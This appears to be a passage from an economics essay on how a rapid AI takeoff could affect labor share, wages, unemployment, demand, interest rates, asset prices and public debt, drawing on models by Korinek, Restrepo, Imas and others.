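In the extreme scenario, machines take over 27 percent of the work people used to do (90 percent of the 30 percent done with AI). If all the pay for that work went to the machines' owners and nothing else changed, the labor share would fall from 60 to 44 percent.

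But as in the earlier example of code and housing, the automated work gets much cheaper and spending on it falls, here by about a third relative to everything else. That money goes to tasks people still do, and the labor share recovers to 49 percent. Finally, the economy needs far more capital than it has, so owners can charge more for it, which lowers the labor share to 45 percent.

Productivity follows a different rule. It rises by roughly the labor share × the share of work done with AI × the gain on that work, with the gain in logarithms:

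0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144

The full model gives 13.4 percent. In the model, automation and assistance raise productivity equally if they save the same amount, but only automation moves the whole wage bill to capital. Replacing a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper therefore barely raises productivity, yet all of the worker's pay goes to capital. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

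### Capital decides whether the average wage rises

Machines make the remaining workers more valuable if there are enough machines. If capital is scarce, its owners keep most of the gain. Korinek and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. They set it at 3 and also test other values. The last column in the next table is their figure for GDP multiplied by their figure for the labor share.

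| Elasticity (extreme scenario) | Capital stock | GDP | Average wage | Total pay of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +34% | +21% | −9.2% | −17% |
| 3 | +56% | +32% | +9.7% | about 0 |
| 6 | +67% | +37% | +18.3% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +82% | +43% | +30.1% | +17% |

In the main version, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total pay is almost exactly the same, because the average counts only people who still have jobs.

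An elasticity of 3 is probably too high for this scenario. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so a 56 percent larger stock means extra capital worth almost two years of output. To build it in the three and a half years from mid-2026, the country would have to invest about half of GDP every year on top of the usual quarter. Even an elasticity of 1 would require extra investment of nearly a third of GDP a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about 2.4 percent of US GDP on data centers in 2026, some of it abroad.

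Korinek and colleagues concede that their value is higher than five years of ordinary saving would support. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computers, which companies can finance worldwide and install in a year or two. That is a fair description of data centers, but it doesn't explain how the economy would add equipment worth two years of GDP. If capital can't grow that quickly, the same advances in AI would bring less growth than in the main version, and the average wage could well fall.

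### Pay cuts or unemployment

Cognitive workers lose in every version of the extreme scenario, but the form of the loss depends on how fast wages adjust. If pay could fall immediately to the level that kept everyone employed, cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and unemployment among these workers would be 2.6 percent, slightly below normal. Hardly anyone would move to other occupations, so wages there would be 70 percent higher.

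If pay closes only a tenth of the gap each year, wages for those who still have cognitive jobs end up 2.8 percent above the path without AI. Unemployment is 24 percent among cognitive workers and 15.2 percent across the whole labor force. Because more people are idle, GDP is 29 percent above the path without AI, compared with 37 percent under flexible pay.

Evidence supports both slow and fast wage adjustment. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely, and people who lose their jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in the next one. Korinek and colleagues chose a speed in between, arguing that employers and workers accept pay cuts more readily when a shock is large, visible and permanent. A forecast of 18 percent unemployment therefore depends on guesses about both wage-setting and AI.

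### What it would cost to compensate the losers

Set GDP without AI in 2030 at 100. The extreme scenario then divides income roughly as follows.

| Income of | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | 37.4 | 25.8 | −11.6 |
| Other workers | 22.6 | 34.5 | +11.9 |
| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 72.1 | +32.1 |
| Total | 100 | 132.4 | +32.4 |

Paying cognitive workers 11.6 would restore their income. That is about 9 percent of the new GDP, roughly the share the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everybody else would still have 95.0, about 50 percent more than the 62.6 they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues say only that the rest of the economy would be more than 20 percent ahead, but their own figures imply a considerably larger gain.

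There is enough income to fund the transfer, but collecting it is harder. If the owners of capital paid for the whole transfer, it would take 16 percent of their income. About 27 of their 72.1 of income goes to replacing worn-out equipment, so the tax would take about a quarter of what remains. A tax that heavy could discourage the investment that keeps wages up. Governments could reduce that problem by taxing land or monopoly profits, but the model includes neither.

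Compensating cognitive workers also gets much harder if AI is widely used but not very productive. In one version, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90 percent of the work it affects, it creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that gain.

Governments might not make these payments. American regions that lost factories to Chinese competition mostly received no compensation on that scale. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance and support for workers changing sectors. If job losses reached unprecedented levels, it proposes new taxes to fund something like a basic income, public investment funds or shares in companies. Anthropic would presumably pay such taxes, but it would also benefit if the payments made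 people more willing to accept fast deployment.

### What the model leaves out

The model can't show individual hardship. Everyone within a group earns the same wage, and an office manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day, though in reality she would probably start near the bottom. The model also leaves out financial crises, policy responses and robots. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it also ignores how people spend less when they lose their income.

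The estimated 34 percent rise in manual workers' wages is too high because it leaves out robots. Part of the rise comes from investment and construction that AI makes worthwhile. Employers who had to pay a third more for physical labor would have a strong reason to buy machines instead.

Other omissions could make the model's projections too conservative. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, and the research doesn't lead to better AI. Several outside economists who read a draft thought this might understate technical progress, while some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

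Even the extreme scenario falls well short of 100%-AI. In that scenario, AI can affect about 80 percent of the work in cognitive occupations by 2030 and does a little under half of it. "Affect" is also a much weaker standard than Davidson's, because it includes tasks where AI only helps a person. A three-year takeoff that began today would go further by 2030, at least in what AI could do.

### Full automation in five years

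*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of them.

In their aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years. Output grows roughly ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual simulation, where growth resembles that of rich countries over the past century. Wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In a 2024 JVI presentation, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek gave AGI within three to five years a probability above 10 percent.

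A small version of their model shows why wages collapse. Let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *L* the number of workers and *K* the amount of capital, in units that each do as much as one worker. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5,

output = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

wage = (output × (1 − s) / L)²

These formulas hold as long as *s* is below K/(K + L). Past that point, the remaining human tasks can't employ all the workers at a good wage. Some workers have to compete directly with machines, so nobody can earn more than it would cost to use a machine instead. Output becomes K + L, and the wage is 1.

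Suppose L is 1, K starts at 3, and machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing all of them over five years.

| Year | Tasks machines can do | Output (capital grows 10% a year) | Wage | Output (capital grows 50% a year) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 60% | 3.7 | 2.21 | 4.2 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 70% | 4.4 | 1.78 | 6.2 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 9.7 | 3.76 |
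| 4 | 90% | 5.4 | 1.00 | 15.8 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.8 | 1.00 | 23.8 | 1.00 |

With slow investment, output grows 14 percent a year on average while wages fall by more than half, reaching their lowest point two years before machines can do everything. With very fast investment, wages rise by two thirds before falling. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Investment can delay the collapse in wages, but once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how much capital there is.

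The numbers only illustrate the mechanism and don't account for improvements in technology. Korinek and Suh find that automated research can raise the return to everything, including labor, so a worker who earns no more than a machine might still earn a decent living. Scarce land and minerals have the opposite effect. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek notes that energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to human labor. Wages may then be too low to cover rent, even if they buy plenty of software.

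If automation stops at 80 or 90 percent of tasks, wages can recover. Korinek and Suh simulate this too, with a burst of automation in cognitive work followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then rise again once capital has caught up and labor is scarce. This scenario may be the better guide to a three-year takeoff, in which AI automates cognitive work long before robots can do the rest. But the model doesn't imply that wages would recover quickly.

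### Wages when machines can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at the long run, when AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. He discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

He separates *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which people value but growth doesn't require. Producing energy is a likely bottleneck, whereas literature and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, because an essential task done only by people would hold back everything else and become so valuable that automating it would be worth almost any amount of computing power.

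After that, labor and computing power simply add up:

output = A × (computing power + the computing power that workers save)

A worker who does a job that would otherwise take 100 units of computing power is worth 100 units. If hardware that can do one accountant's job costs $15,000 and lasts five years, it costs about $3,000 a year plus interest and electricity, and no accountant could earn much more than that. This limit also applies to supplementary work, because if a job paid more than the cost of the computing power needed to automate it, someone would automate it.

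Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output, and the labor share approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo finds that average wages still end up higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. Much of the difference may come from the starting point. In the small model above, the final wage of 1 is also what people would earn with no automation. It is low only compared with wages in the middle of the process, when the economy has many machines that can't replace workers.

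The labor share would take time to disappear. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income can't exceed humans' share of total computing power, counting brains as computers. If AI matched the computing power of 3.5 billion workers, labor would get at most half of income. That would happen between about 2032 and 2036, using his range for the brain (10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second) and assuming that the total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing 3.4-fold a year. The token-based estimate in the previous section puts it at the end of 2028. So even if AI could do everything tomorrow, the shortage of chips would protect wages for a while, and how long depends on how efficiently AI uses the chips.

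### New tasks

The usual reason for optimism about jobs is that automation has always come with new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the US from 1947 to 1987, but that from 1987 to 2017 about one new task appeared for every two automated.

One of the most important assumptions in the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model is that no new tasks are created. In that scenario, about 23 percent of cognitive workers would eventually have to find other occupations. According to the paper's equations, one new cognitive task for every two automated would lower that to about 10 percent. With capital in unlimited supply, the labor share would then fall to 57 percent instead of 49.

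Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks can protect workers from AGI. They argue that new jobs recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that can do each of these could do the new job from the start. The argument is hard to dispute for AI that can do everything, but it is much weaker for AI that still has gaps. New jobs could combine the things AI is still bad at, as long as people can think of them and train for them faster than AI improves. A three-year takeoff would leave very little time to do either.

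Cheaper work can also create more jobs of the same kind. If AI halves the labor in a contract and clients then order three times as many contracts, law firms need more lawyers. Some economists who read the Anthropic Institute's draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. They nearly always shrink in the model, because its elasticity of 0.5 is too low for demand to rise that much.

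### Demand for human service

People's preference for human service could slow growth, but it could also protect wages. Restrepo thinks the quantity of AI services will often overcome this preference. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have a tireless system that matched the world's best therapists and knew you perfectly, or deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

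His examples are persuasive for services that people buy for the result. They don't cover jobs where people are partly paying for a human, such as priest, judge or live musician. Korinek and Suh call these *nostalgic jobs*, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

The share of tasks that must be reserved for people to raise wages depends on how much capital there is. In the five-year example with slow investment, reserving 10 percent of tasks does not raise wages by the fifth year, because too many workers compete for those tasks. Reserving 20 percent raises the wage from 1 to 1.34. With fast investment, reserving 10 percent raises it to 4.8. A rich society that wanted human judges, teachers and performers could therefore pay them very well, though perhaps only after some years of low wages while many other workers competed for those jobs.

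### The evidence on jobs so far

AI has not yet had a large effect on total employment. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement...*, puts this group's employment 19 percent below that of its peers. Their research uses ADP payroll records, which show employment by age and occupation in far more detail than most surveys.

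A gap that large among beginners can easily exist in a healthy job market. If 8 percent of workers are aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of those are in the most exposed jobs, losing 13 to 19 percent of those jobs would lower total employment by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The gap may also overstate the loss, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and takes a less exposed job instead lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

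The cause is harder to establish. Employers may have stopped hiring junior programmers because AI does their work, but technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed ones can't fully separate these explanations when the same jobs were affected by both. One would expect this pattern from early automation, since beginners often do the well-defined tasks that AI is good at, but it is little evidence of whether experienced workers will be affected next.

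Studies of other places and periods disagree, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews several of them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers in Denmark adopted chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed. Their study covers the first years of chatbots, so it is good evidence that use alone doesn't cause rapid disruption, but we can't learn much from it about AI agents that work for hours without help. Albanesi and colleagues found that European jobs exposed to AI grew, especially skilled ones, but their data come from before generative AI, when the technology mostly made predictions and classified things. Bonfiglioli and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI adoption reduced employment across local US job markets.

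The quiet job market is also weak evidence for any one of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios over the others. All three start from the same estimate that AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, and they barely diverge before the end of 2027, so today's employment figures would be almost the same in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how fast AI's abilities, its use and the resulting productivity gains are growing. Unemployment among experienced cognitive workers would be particularly useful to watch, since it has normally been about 2.9 percent and changes in the hiring of beginners can't explain a rise in it.

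## Demand, interest rates and asset prices

A takeoff that moved income from workers to owners of capital could leave too few buyers for what the economy produces, as Martin Ford has argued. Alex Imas, who writes Ghosts of Electricity, modeled this possibility to see whether AI could make the economy shrink.

### Who buys the output

Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and the workers may be better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no wages to spend. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them. Machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle, and nobody has a reason to build more.

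In a real economy, income would move from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners, who spend much less of any extra dollar. Firms would see weak demand and produce less. They would then cut investment, which would weaken demand further. In Imas's simplest version there is no investment at all, so

output = basic spending / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Basic spending is what people spend regardless of their income. Before AI, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. Output equals basic spending divided by the unspent share of each extra dollar. With basic spending of 38, that is 38 / 0.38 = 100. If AI lowers labor's share to 5 percent, average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Prices drop by 30 percent, but people already have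 most of what they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

Owners may invest the income they don't spend, so Imas adds investment in a second version, where firms invest 15 percent of output before AI arrives. After labor's share collapses, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep output at 100. He considers that unrealistic without many more profitable projects, and output falls to about 37.

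But a fast takeoff would need investment on that scale. Growth of 15 percent a year would take investment of about 70 percent of GDP, by the arithmetic in the section on chips and factories, unless capital becomes much more productive. An economy that is very short of factories and power plants doesn't have too much saving. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario leads to a similar conclusion. In the version with scarce capital, workers' total pay falls by about 10, if GDP without AI is 100. At Imas's spending rates, workers would spend 9 less and owners 6 more, so total consumer spending would fall by 3, while the extra investment in that version comes to nearly a third of GDP every year.

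Owners might also find new things to buy. Imas's example of satisfied demand is lighting, whose real price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much light. They spent the savings on other things, including products nobody in 1800 had imagined, such as air conditioning. AI could make life-extending treatments available too.

Lower interest rates normally help when people save too much, but rates can't fall much below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. Falling prices make this limit more harmful. If prices fall 30 percent over three years, cash gains about 13 percent a year in buying power, and no firm will borrow to build something that earns less than that. The limit does no harm in an investment boom with very high returns. But if weak demand has left firms with nothing worth building, the central bank has to raise total spending in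 some other way, perhaps by financing payments to households. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, discusses why inflation targeting may work badly when productivity rises this fast.

Governments can also restore demand directly. In the example without investment, workers would need an income of 57 to keep output at 100, so with wages of 5 they would need transfers worth 52 percent of GDP. If firms invested 30 percent of output, transfers of about 9 percent would be enough. Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does, with shares that people can't sell. Three years is a short time to build up such a fund, and cash payments are quicker. The US sent its first pandemic checks in 2020 within weeks of passing the law that authorized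 them.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't make growth negative, though weak demand could push it toward the low end of forecasts. That seems right for the long run, but a recession is easier to imagine during a three-year transition. AI running on existing chips might replace many office workers within a year. Meanwhile, shortages of memory and electrical equipment might keep firms from investing their profits, and legislators might still be arguing about benefits. People who still had jobs might spend less for fear of losing them. Such a recession would become a permanent decline only if investment, monetary policy and transfers all failed for years.

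Seth Benzell and colleagues describe a slower way automation could shrink the economy. Young people save out of their wages, so lower wages eventually lead to less capital. In one of their simulations, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. But each period in their model lasts 30 to 40 years, so this could hardly happen within a three-year takeoff.

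### The interest-rate rule

Weak demand would push interest rates down, but an expected growth boom should push them up. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon, and some will want to borrow against their future income.

Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate of r, meaning the rate after inflation. She values a dollar next year less than a dollar today for two reasons. She is impatient, which takes off ρ (rho) percent. She will also be richer, and each 1 percent rise in her consumption makes an extra dollar worth γ (gamma) percent less to her. If her consumption grows at rate g, next year's dollar is worth about ρ + γg percent less. At a lower interest rate she would rather borrow, and at a higher one she would save more. The market balances when

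r = ρ + γ × g

With ρ at 1 percent, a rise in growth from 2 to 15 percent has the following effect:

| γ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 31% |

The yield on a ten-year bond depends on expected growth over all ten years. If γ is 1 and everyone expects growth of 2 percent for five years and 15 percent for the next five, the yield should be 9.5 percent. If investors give that path only a 10 percent chance and otherwise expect 2 percent growth throughout, the yield should be about 3.5 percent, half a point above normal. Yields can therefore be low even when investors see a small but real chance of a takeoff.

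Fear of extinction should also raise rates, because nobody benefits from savings after everyone is dead. A 1 percent chance of extinction each year has the same effect as people discounting the future by an extra percentage point a year, and adds about 1 point to r. Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive lowers rates, because they want safe savings to draw on if it leaves them poor. Uncertainty about future income lowers rates for the same reason.

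### What bond markets seemed to expect

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be 1 percentage point higher, real rates were usually 0.2 to 1 point higher. The average was about 0.5 points in the paper's comparisons of changes over time. Expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates. The direction of the effect is well supported, but estimating its size in a takeoff requires extrapolating far beyond the data, because none of these countries faced anything like 15 percent growth.

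The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner is more limited. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. That supports this effect for individuals, but an extinction risk would affect both lenders and borrowers.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

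Real interest rates have not risen much since the end of 2022. Ten-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded 1.6 percent then and between about 1.7 and 2.3 percent during 2025. If AI alone explained a rise of 0.4 percentage points, the rise would imply about an 8 percent chance of the growth path in the earlier example, or 13 percent with γ at 0.53, the average in Chow and colleagues' estimates. But government deficits and central-bank policy could easily account for the whole rise. Under the simple rule, a yield near 2 percent is inconsistent with investors mainly expecting explosive growth in consumption within ten years.

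It fits a three-year takeoff in AI's capabilities much better. If AI could do all cognitive work by 2031 but firms then took a decade to use it, consumption might grow only a little faster before a ten-year bond matured. Bond yields are therefore evidence about AI's economic impact, and only indirectly about its capabilities.

### Why the bond market might mislead

One objection is that few bond traders expect a takeoff or have thought about one. An investor who does expect one can bet on rising rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, but she has to pay the interest on them while she waits, and may run out of money before others agree with her. She also can't profit from a bet on human extinction. Many of the largest bondholders, such as insurers and central banks, buy bonds for reasons largely unrelated to growth.

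Even if markets understand AI perfectly, the gains may go to people who don't determine bond prices. The g in the rule is the growth of bond buyers' consumption. If these buyers expect AI to reduce their consumption by 2 percent a year, they will accept a real rate of −1 percent (with γ at 1), however fast the rest of the economy grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models such an economy. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Investors require shares to return over 20 percentage points more than safe bonds, up from 6.

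Maresca (2025) found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's model, people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control, so they compete to build wealth before then. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before AI arrives, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. The two results show how much the effect on interest rates depends on who ends up owning AI.

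Saving could also rise because people worry about their jobs, as PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues. PIMCO manages bond funds and would benefit if investors believed this, but the reasoning is standard economics, and surveys of household saving could test it.

Another objection is about what people will buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that their rule can fail when new goods become available. Someone who expects a treatment in 2035 that adds twenty healthy years to her life may save heavily for it now, even if she expects to be rich by then. The rule still holds for people who expect extinction, because they have no reason to save for a treatment they don't expect to live to buy.

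### How bonds react to new AI models

Long-term interest rates reflect many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how US bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

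The simple rule predicts that yields would rise if the releases made investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to check whether each release was good news about AI progress. After 17 releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner, and yields clearly fell. After the other 13, they expected it later, and yields barely changed.

The sample was small, with only 30 release dates, and by 2025 the releases were so close together that the periods around them overlapped. To test whether the results could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Yields fell more in the three weeks on each side of all 30 releases than chance would normally explain. The evidence was weaker for six weeks on each side. The result for the good-news releases did not depend on any single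 date.

Applying the simple rule anyway implies that the 30 releases together lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. It is hard to believe that investors became so much gloomier because AI kept doing better than expected, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This is what one would expect if investors thought closed models would enrich a few owners and open models would spread the gains, though other differences between the two kinds of release could also explain it.

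These tests suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI. They also suggest that good news about AI has lowered interest rates in recent years, which makes it much harder to treat low rates as a sign that investors expect slow AI progress.

### Shares, land and old bonds

A takeoff would probably raise companies' profits, but it could lower the value of their shares. Investors discount future profits at the interest rate, which faster growth would also raise. If output grew by 15 percent a year instead of 2 percent for three years, and profits kept pace, later profits would be 43 percent higher. If γ is 1, the higher interest rate would cancel that gain exactly. If γ is 2, those profits would be worth 30 percent less today, and if it is 0.5, they would be worth 20 percent more. Profits might grow faster than output as income shifted from workers to owners, which would raise share values.

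AI companies' own shares are even harder to value. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, or a government could take over a company whose technology had become too powerful to leave in private hands. Today's AI companies could also fail, as most early car companies did even though cars transformed the 20th century. The winner might be a company whose shares the public can't buy, or one that doesn't exist yet.

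Investors might nevertheless pay a high price for AI shares as insurance. A programmer who expects AI to take her job can buy shares that will rise if it does. Chen (2026) models this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*, where AI shares are expensive because they do well when AI displaces their owners' other income. Chen had AI agents write everything except the preface, and the model is a theoretical argument and does not measure the effect. Investors in Chen's model accept low returns on AI shares, whereas those in Maresca's model demand very high returns on shares in general. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting reaction to new AI models in either the S&P 500 index of large US companies or Nvidia's shares.

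Land looks like a safer bet, since AI can't make more of it. Its rent could rise a great deal if AI replaced workers but still needed sites and minerals. The price depends on the interest rate as well:

price of land = yearly rent / (interest rate − growth of rent)

A plot that rents for $10,000 a year is worth $500,000 if the interest rate is 3 percent and rents grow 1 percent a year. If the rent doubles and then grows 6 percent a year, but the interest rate rises to 10 percent, the plot is still worth $500,000. The effect would also depend on location, as land near a power plant might rise sharply in value while land near empty offices lost value.

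Higher interest rates would hurt the owners of old bonds most. If the ten-year real rate rose from 2 to 9.5 percent, a ten-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at the end would lose about half its value. Banks and pension funds hold a lot of bonds, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after a much smaller rise in rates. If investors suddenly came to expect a takeoff, the rise in rates could therefore cause a financial crisis before the economy grew any faster.

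### Public debt and taxes

Moderately faster growth helps governments, because tax revenue rises with income while much of their spending does not. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, estimates the effect using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion, but benefits and other mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Half a point of extra growth would hold federal debt near 124 percent of GDP in 2055, instead of 172 percent.

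Yields may also have fallen because good news about AI makes the US government more likely to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

A takeoff would also change what governments can tax. Suppose a government collects 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of income from capital. In the extreme scenario for 2030, its revenue rises by about 20 percent, from 24 to 29 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, while GDP rises by 32 percent. The extra revenue would cover less than half of the amount needed to restore cognitive workers' income.

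Interest costs could rise before any of that revenue arrived. The US government's debt is about 100 percent of GDP. If investors saw a takeoff coming and real interest rates rose by 6 percentage points, the government would pay an extra 3 percent of GDP a year, roughly what it spends on defense, once it had refinanced half of its debt. Three years of 15 percent growth would then shrink the existing debt to about 66 percent of GDP, before adding interest and new borrowing. A country that used little AI would pay the higher world interest rates without getting the growth.

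### If the takeoff comes late

Investors can be right that AI will take off and still lose much of their money if it happens later than they expected. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on chips that last five years, and its investors want a return of 10 percent. The chips have to earn about $264 billion a year after running costs. If customers arrive two years late, the chips earn that amount for only three years, and the investment is worth only $542 billion at the time of purchase. A five-year takeoff would still be extraordinarily fast, but it could nearly halve the value of chips that companies bought in expectation of a three-year one.

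Storm (2025) predicts a worse outcome in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. He argues that adding data and chips won't produce AGI, and that a planned $5 trillion of data-center investment between 2026 and 2030 will end in a crash. AI's measured capabilities have kept improving since he wrote, which counts against his claim about AGI. His prediction of a crash doesn't depend on that claim, because capable AI can still earn too little to justify the investment.

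An AI investment boom can have lasting benefits even if it ends in a crash. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which investors overestimate the returns on AI. High share prices lead firms to invest more, and interest rates rise during this build-up. The new capital shifts income to wealthy owners, who save much of it, so interest rates eventually settle below their original level. If investors recognize their mistake after firms have built enough capital, share prices fall but the economy keeps the larger capital stock and wages are higher. If they recognize it too early, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

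His argument works best for assets that last. The railways stayed in use long after their investors had lost money, and power stations and grid connections built for AI would also be useful for decades. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so if nobody replaced them, much of what the boom had paid for would soon be gone.

A bust would hurt the wider economy as well. If AI investment reached the $1.4 trillion that JPMorgan forecasts for 2027 and then fell by half, suppliers would lose $700 billion a year in orders, a little over 2 percent of US GDP, though some of those orders go abroad. Lenders to the AI companies would share the losses. If households also cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lost on shares, a $10 trillion fall in the stock market would reduce demand by another $300 billion.

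A crash would also slow AI. Laboratories would find it harder to pay for larger training runs, and chipmakers would cancel new plants that would take years to restart. Investors' loss of faith in a three-year takeoff could therefore make it take much longer, unless better software made up for the missing chips.

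## What economists and forecasters expect

Economists and AI researchers have published explicit forecasts of economic growth, whereas bond prices reveal investors' expectations only indirectly. Cunningham (2025) collected 14 of these forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, and the highest from Epoch AI's GATE model. Estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, Goldman Sachs and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) fall in between.

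| Forecast | Growth added per year (percentage points) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US total factor productivity over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labor productivity in countries like the US and UK |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labor productivity in the ten years after wide adoption |
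| BIS | 2.5 | GDP, assuming 1.5 points of extra productivity growth |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Output, if machines can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | World output by 2035, under default settings |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The two largest figures are total growth rates, and Korinek and Suh's depends on full automation. Productivity gains also lead to more investment, so the same advance looks larger in a GDP forecast than in a productivity forecast. But these differences explain only a small part of the spread. After ten years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of annual growth would make a country 0.7 percent richer than it would otherwise be, while 30 percent annual growth would make it almost 14 times as rich as it was at the start.

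People in the AI industry tend to give high growth forecasts. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean 100 percent growth a year, but three doublings in a decade would require only 23 percent a year. Central banks are far more cautious. According to Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's main forecast is that AI might lift trend growth per head to 2.1 percent for ten years.

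### How Acemoglu gets 0.07

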